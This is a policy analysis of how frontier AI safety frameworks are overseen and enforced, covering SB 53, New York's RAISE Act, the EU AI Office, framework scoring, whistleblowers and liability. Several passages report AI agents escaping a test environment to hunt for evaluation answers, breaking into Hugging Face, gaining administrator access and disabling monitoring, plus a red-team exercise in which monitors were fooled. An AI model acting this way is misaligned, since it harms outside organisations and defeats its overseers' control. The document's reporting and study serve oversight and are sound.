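In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do so every three months or on another agreed schedule, according to PolicyRisk. The law firm Sidley notes that these summaries are confidential. The office also receives reports of dangerous incidents.

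The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gave the office two positions and $618,000 for this work, specifically to set up the channels for receiving reports and summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same proposal gave the office three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing household pets in evacuations. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million.

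These numbers are less alarming than the chemical ones because there are few frontier developers. If eight companies each sent four summaries a year, two people would have 32 to read. They could manage that, but they couldn't repeat the tests behind the summaries, and SB 53 gives them no right to examine the models. They also have little to compare a framework with because, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

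ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The first public allegation of a violation, over GPT-5.3-Codex, came from a watchdog group, which fits that prediction.

New York is building its oversight capacity from almost nothing. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's separate enforcement unit had a leader but was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes. Large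 developers will pay for the state's oversight, as banks do in Europe. DIGIT can penalize developers for some failures to disclose information or pay these charges, but not for setting a permissive threshold.

Illinois leaves most of the technical checking to the private auditors that developers must hire from 2028. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position, because it receives signatories' unredacted frameworks and can demand access to their models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle the rest of the AI Act and promote European AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has technical staff who test models under voluntary agreements with developers. No statute requires developers to submit their frameworks to CAISI.

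| Body | Staff and money | What it receives | Access to models | Power over a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 positions, $618,000 (proposed) | Incident reports and risk summaries | None under SB 53 | None |
| California Department of Justice | 8 positions, $2.2 million (proposed) | Tips and complaints | Only through legal action | Can sue over a broken framework but not a lax one |
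| New York's DIGIT | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Registrations, incident reports and quarterly risk assessments | None under the RAISE Act | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Unredacted frameworks | Can demand it | Can require a provider to reduce a risk |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2024, under an earlier name | What developers agree to share | By agreement | None of its own |

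### Carnegie's advice to California

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the basic design of SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench methods that don't work, but waiting for better evidence leaves people unprotected. Under SB 53, companies disclose the evidence behind their practices, and government bodies verify the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues outlined this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), before the law passed.

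Regulators can't yet fully verify what firms write. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also predicts that a few early choices will shape the system for years, including which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials sort through incident reports. The level of detail may matter most for checking compliance, because a reviewer can't show that a company broke a vague promise.

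Government and AI developers compete for the few people able to do this work. One of the report's writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who proposed the licensed certifiers and was on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI.

California officials want to go further than current law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published eight days after the Carnegie report, recommends that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent tests throughout a model's development and use, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. These proposals would need new legislation.

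The auditing laws that Newsom signed in September are much milder. One of them, SB 813, creates state-approved verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The criteria for approving verifiers are due by 1 May 2027, and the register of auditors under the other law, AB 1405, doesn't start until 2029.

Other proposals would give officials power over the plans. The LAO, the California legislature's fiscal adviser, describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to review companies' protection plans. The commission could revoke their yearly certification and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a model's capabilities. Company fees would help fund it. In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would let regulators scrutinise model development more closely and require audits by state-licensed auditors,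 according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026).

New York could also pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. Other states then wouldn't have to collect the same information themselves, though someone would still have to evaluate it.

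### What private reviewers can see

METR has had much better access than any American state regulator. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, which it couldn't have done by testing a single public model.

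One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing an AI model that wanted to escape monitoring, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Nobody could have learned either fact by reading Anthropic's framework.

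The access has limits. Some of METR's evidence came from the companies' own statements, including assurances that they had not intentionally trained their models' written reasoning to look readable. A reviewer relying on such statements can't easily tell if they are wrong. Companies also decide how much to share. METR said it had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 when it tested the model, which made the results hard to interpret, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

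Companies can also control what the public sees. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's October study could see METR's judgement but couldn't check it. A bank can't turn away the ECB, but California doesn't require AI developers to hire outside evaluators, so a developer that disliked METR's conclusions could decline to invite it back.

### Scoring frameworks from outside

Anyone can evaluate a published framework without the company's permission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies could already have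 written much better frameworks.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one briefly and then releasing the model anyway. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to companies' internal use than to external accountability.

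The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A developer might ignore its own detailed framework, or test its models carefully despite having a short, vague one. The scores also depend on whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could raise its score just by promising more. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. Scores also go out of date quickly, as when Anthropic removed its pause commitment about two months after the study appeared.

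Scoring is still a way to notice, with little work, when a company weakens its text. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell weakening from reasonable revision when companies publish no log of changes. A regulator with two staff could make this comparison, but couldn't use it to learn whether a model had crossed a threshold.

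### Whistleblowers

Employees may know that a test was badly designed or that managers ignored its result. A specific tip can save a small regulator months of searching by showing investigators which records to demand.

But SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Covered employees may report a serious danger to the public as well as a violation of the law. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That could cover reporting a firm's violation of its own framework, but a permissive threshold isn't illegal, so an engineer who reported one might have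 no protection.

New York's attorney general promoted a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September 2026. Even with legal protection, an employee who reports how a company reached a determination may be easy to identify if few people knew. Investigators also need enough expertise to recognise which tips are serious.

### Would government thresholds be easier to check?

Supporters of developer-set thresholds can reply that a government too weak to review a framework could not write a good threshold either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Transportation Research Board says that limits on results can be hard to monitor and may encourage firms to prepare for the test instead of reducing the risk.

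The reply is partly right, but each arrangement needs different skills.

| Arrangement | Main skills the public body needs |
|---|---|
| Government-set threshold | Choosing and updating a limit and a test; running the test on each model |
| Approval of each developer's plan | Finding gaps in each company's argument, again after every material change |
| Licensed private certifiers | Telling a strict certifier from a lenient one |
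| Developer-set threshold with penalties | Proving that a company broke its own commitments |

A government limit concentrates the hardest judgements in one place. Once experts have chosen the test, the people who run it don't have to debate with each company whether its limit is defensible. This saves the most labour when there are many firms. Suppose it takes 20 experts to write and update the limits and one more to test each developer, while reviewing a developer's own plan takes three. With *n* developers, government limits need

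20 + *n*

experts and plan review needs 3*n*, so government limits need fewer people only if there are more than 10 developers. For 1,000 chemical plants, the totals would be 1,020 and 3,000. For six frontier developers, they would be 26 and 18.

These staffing numbers are invented, but they show why a common argument for fixed rules, that such rules need fewer skilled inspectors, is weaker for AI. They also understate the staff needed for plan review, because a regulator that approves plans needs its own criterion, and so needs some of the same 20 experts. The ECB had both a common rulebook and teams that examined each bank's models.

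Because the company has already written the standard, penalties for breaking a framework require the least technical skill to enforce, but only if the wording is clear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general would have to interpret the framework and might also have to assess the model's long-range autonomy.

Any of these arrangements works better if officials can examine the model and the developer's test records. An American legislature could give its regulator the same right to demand access that the EU's AI Office has, even before the regulator finishes hiring.

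## Does liability change what developers do?

If regulators can't check a developer's threshold in advance, the main pressure on the developer is what it expects to pay after something goes wrong. In theory, that expectation makes a solvent firm careful. Researchers can test the theory where a court or legislature has changed the liability of some firms but not others.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that the threat of liability had made subsidiaries of US companies more careful about pollution. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling mattered most in parts of the country where lower courts had been tougher on parents. Subsidiaries there increased their toxic emissions by 5–9% relative to others, apparently because they invested less in pollution control and not because they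 produced more.

Firms can also respond to liability by escaping it. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins studied industries whose hazards might lead to lawsuits decades later. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A small company with few assets often can't pay the damages a court awards. Such a company couldn't afford to train a frontier model, but a large developer could still leave the riskiest uses of its models to startups.

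The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no significant link between doctors' risk of being sued and the quality of care. Insurance may be part of the reason, since insurers often charge a careless surgeon about the same premium as a careful one.

Liability can also make the people who use a product less careful. American manufacturers of small aircraft stop being liable for most accidents once a plane is 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that planes became less likely to crash after reaching that age, and that pilots and owners took more precautions. The study can't show whether liability improves aircraft design, because the manufacturers had built these planes years earlier. But holding AI developers liable could similarly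 make customers who build software around a model less careful, and those customers also control some of the risk.

The pollution study is the closest to the developers' situation because it concerns companies deciding how much to spend on protecting outsiders. But it measured emissions that plants report every year, and none of these studies tests whether liability prevents rare catastrophes.

### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

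The nuclear industry is a closer example of that problem. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from a reactor accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on their liability.

Each large nuclear plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total available is

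$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion.

American nuclear operators owe nothing beyond their liability cap, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, roughly four times the American cap. In return for the cap, operators give up many of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

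The shared fund does little to penalize the operator at fault. After a $10 billion accident, each operator would owe about $100 million per reactor, whether or not it caused the accident. An operator's own losses are a stronger incentive to prevent accidents. The Three Mile Island accident ruined a nearly new reactor, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion, many times the $71 million that the insurance pools paid out.

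The fund gives operators a reason to monitor each other. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and tells the industry's chief executives which operators are doing badly. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes this peer pressure. But operators also feared that another accident would end public support for nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets safety limits and keeps inspectors at every plant. We therefore can't tell from the industry's safety record how much the liability system contributed.

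A similar fund for AI would have far fewer members. Six developers would have to promise about $2.7 billion each to match the nuclear total, and each would pay a sixth of the cost of a rival's disaster, compared with about 1% for a reactor. The larger share would give developers a much stronger reason to monitor each other, but they would have to reveal tests and training methods that they now keep secret. SB 3444, the failed Illinois bill, would have offered protection from liability without requiring such a fund or inspectors.

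### Insurers' exclusions and Europe's abandoned directive

Ordinary insurance can make firms safer if the premium depends on the risk. Michigan once had a public fund that paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that closing the fund and making owners rely on private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. Insurers charged more for old or badly equipped tanks, so owners replaced them.

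Those insurers had years of records on leaking tanks. Some insurers have begun to withdraw from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of corporate policy. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Those businesses may then demand that the developer cover their losses, which would move some of the risk back to the company that chose the threshold.

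Developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.6% of the $50 billion harm in the earlier example. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident", according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If Anthropic is right, compulsory insurance couldn't make developers pay for the worst harms, and no insurer would be examining their thresholds to protect its own money.

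In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made lawsuits easier to win. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

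The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps part of the idea. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A court may presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company could not use it if an AI system hacked its servers.

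### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and later explained that the agents had been looking for answers to the tasks in their evaluation.

Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case two years earlier, in which a model under test creates a computer worm that escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer might be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but noted that courts usually excuse harm that nobody could have foreseen.

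Foreseeability is central to California's case. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI late that month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state's evidence includes OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

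The state makes these further allegations, none of which a court has yet decided:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing its models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, carrying out about 17,600 actions.
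- OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- Agents also uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a software library, and obtained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.
- OpenAI privately told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The figures for the message board, the attack and RubyGems come from EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Hugging Face's reconstruction of its logs also shows about 17,600 actions by the attackers, so the state isn't the only source for that number.

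### Conduct, statements and OpenAI's answer

The case is about both what OpenAI did and what it said. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strong monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also argues that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of the community. If OpenAI had openly admitted that its test environments were weak, the state would have lost much of its argument about deception, but it could still have sued over the testing because a nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement.

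*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify misaligned behaviour by agents. He also said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

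*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This could help either side in the lawsuit. If other labs had the same weakness, OpenAI could argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but California could argue that a problem every lab knew about was easier to foresee.

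### Why SB 53 didn't cover the attack

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Agents that escape a test environment through a software flaw may not fit the fourth kind, because such an escape isn't necessarily deception.

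The gap was partly deliberate. Legislators weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents so that it applied only when someone suffered physical harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. As a result, a developer whose agents escape containment must report the incident if they disable a hospital's equipment, but may not have to if they break into a software company. Break-ins like the latter are more common, and reporting them would give officials an early warning. Weil's proposal for punitive damages also depends on courts hearing about such near misses.

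SB 53's penalty for breaking a published framework does not require harm. If OpenAI's framework clearly promised to secure test environments, and OpenAI broke that promise, the state could seek up to $1 million. But the state alleges a breach of "internal policies", which may be different documents from the published framework.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to change the law so that developers must monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity standards, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for them.

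### How large the penalties could be

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 40 minutes of its revenue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the law treats as a large developer, the penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, so the table applies the maximum penalties to several possible counts. The first four rows use a single violation or numbers from the state's allegations, and the million customers in the last row are hypothetical.

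| Law | What counts as a violation | Maximum total | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One broken promise | $1 million | 0.008% |
| SB 53 | Each of 80 losses of control | $80 million | 0.6% |
| Unfair Competition Law | Each of 80 losses of control | $200,000 | 0.002% |
| Unfair Competition Law | Each of 17,600 actions against Hugging Face | $44 million | 0.3% |
| Unfair Competition Law | Each of 1 million misled customers | $2.5 billion | 19% |

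Courts have based penalties on large numbers of violations before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

By this calculation, misleading statements can cost a developer much more than the unsafe conduct they conceal, because one statement can reach millions of people. A developer could lower that risk by improving its tests or by saying less about them. SB 53's penalties alone would justify buying the $30 million safeguard in the earlier example only if the state could prove 30 violations a year without it.

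The order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the money. Other plaintiffs have asked for stronger orders. Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October under the state's deceptive trade practices law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a requirement that a court-appointed expert approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety, seeks sweeping reforms*). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Both suits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups want a court order against five developers, citing the July attack and later incidents involving Anthropic's models.

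If Texas won everything it asked for, OpenAI would need outside approval for new models, much as a British oil platform does. But the approval would come from one expert answering to one judge, without a published limit or a regulator's staff. The requirement would apply only to OpenAI, so a company that had set a looser threshold could keep releasing models without approval until somebody sued it too.

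### What OpenAI changed, and when

The timing makes it hard to credit the lawsuit with OpenAI's reforms. OpenAI reported stronger safeguards and monitoring in August, and paused some internal work on its Astra model early that month. Bonta didn't announce the investigation until September. The company said the new measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it accepted both before any state had sued over the attack.

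A general fear of lawsuits might still have contributed, as might embarrassment, pressure from customers, or the alarm of engineers who had watched their own systems attack another company. But if the state's account is accurate, fear of lawsuits had not been enough in May and June, when OpenAI allegedly missed the warning signs even though the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute had been in force for decades. The prospect of liability also did not lead BP to replace the drum at Texas City.

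The suit may also affect how much developers are willing to reveal, because a competitor that had published less than OpenAI would have given the state less evidence. To show that the danger continues, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents could disable their monitoring, and its November research report, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The figure of 80 losses of control also came from OpenAI.

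OpenAI may already have become more guarded. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A company that could be penalized for each incident has an obvious reason not to hand over a complete list, but safety researchers need that list to find out what went wrong. Requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce the advantage of staying quiet.

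### Causation and written policies in injury suits

Private suits over chatbots have begun to test how victims can prove that a model caused harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with claims that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and found the alleged link to the death strong enough for the case to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

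The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They later alleged that the company had weakened its written rules for how ChatGPT should handle conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denied causing the death, arguing that Raine had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. To support their allegation, the parents compared successive versions of a document that OpenAI chose to publish. Victims of a catastrophe could compare versions of a safety framework in the same way, so a developer that loosened a threshold shortly before an accident would have trouble defending the change.

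Proving causation would be harder if a third party used the model as a weapon. Courts in different states disagree about when a gun manufacturer is liable for a shooting, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement over AI. They add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair. Such limits would weaken deterrence even for a developer that could pay in full.

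### How liability affects the wording of a framework

A developer can reduce its legal risk by making its safety commitments vaguer, without changing what it does. Suppose one company promises that staff will watch every test of a model without safeguards and cut off the model's network access within ten minutes of an alarm. Another promises only "appropriate monitoring". Each runs 200 such tests a year and takes longer than ten minutes to respond in 10 of them. The first company has broken its promise 10 times and could owe $10 million under SB 53, while a prosecutor would struggle to show that the second broke any promise.

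After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a federal judge dismissed investors' claims based on BP's general assurances about safety, but allowed some based on specific statements about how it was carrying out its reforms. OpenAI could not have defended itself in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by calling its framework "ambiguous" if the framework had specified exactly when the safeguards applied.

SB 53 penalises a deficient framework but doesn't say how precise a threshold must be, so it does only a little to limit vagueness. Developers also have a commercial reason to be precise, because detailed promises are more convincing to customers and governments. SB 53's penalties are so low that this benefit could easily outweigh the legal risk. A precise promise becomes much riskier for the developer when breaking it can support a much larger claim, such as negligence after a catastrophe.

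Developers can also limit their legal risk by keeping separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework and Responsible Scaling Policy. This may be good for safety if developers would otherwise drop their more ambitious goals. But readers who know only the voluntary policy may think it is legally enforceable.

The separation gives less protection against the kind of case California has brought. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements in any public document, so a false claim in a voluntary policy or blog post could still lead to penalties. Honestly stating a goal is much safer than claiming that a safeguard already works, so developers have reason to phrase their plans as intentions and to check their claims about current safeguards carefully.

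No developer has said that it weakened a threshold to avoid liability. Anthropic gave other reasons for ending its pause commitment, and it had moved towards informal estimates before SB 53 existed. The documents are consistent with the idea that liability encourages vaguer promises, but the evidence is circumstantial.

There is better evidence that liability can make a company disclose more. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated or omitted a material fact. They don't have to prove intent or carelessness. Damages can reach the full price of the shares, although the company can reduce them by showing that the price fell for other reasons. For an offering of $56 billion to $63 billion, the possible liability is more than 50,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

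In its share-offering documents, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI-research threshold and warned that a catastrophe might be too large for the insurance industry to cover. A strict rule with a very large penalty seems to have led the company to disclose information that its safety publications presented less prominently, if at all.

However, securities law doesn't require Anthropic to reduce the danger it describes. The company can satisfy its duty to investors by warning them that a model might cause a catastrophe, and that warning would also make it harder for them to sue if the catastrophe happened. People harmed by the model would still have to bring a separate claim for their injuries.
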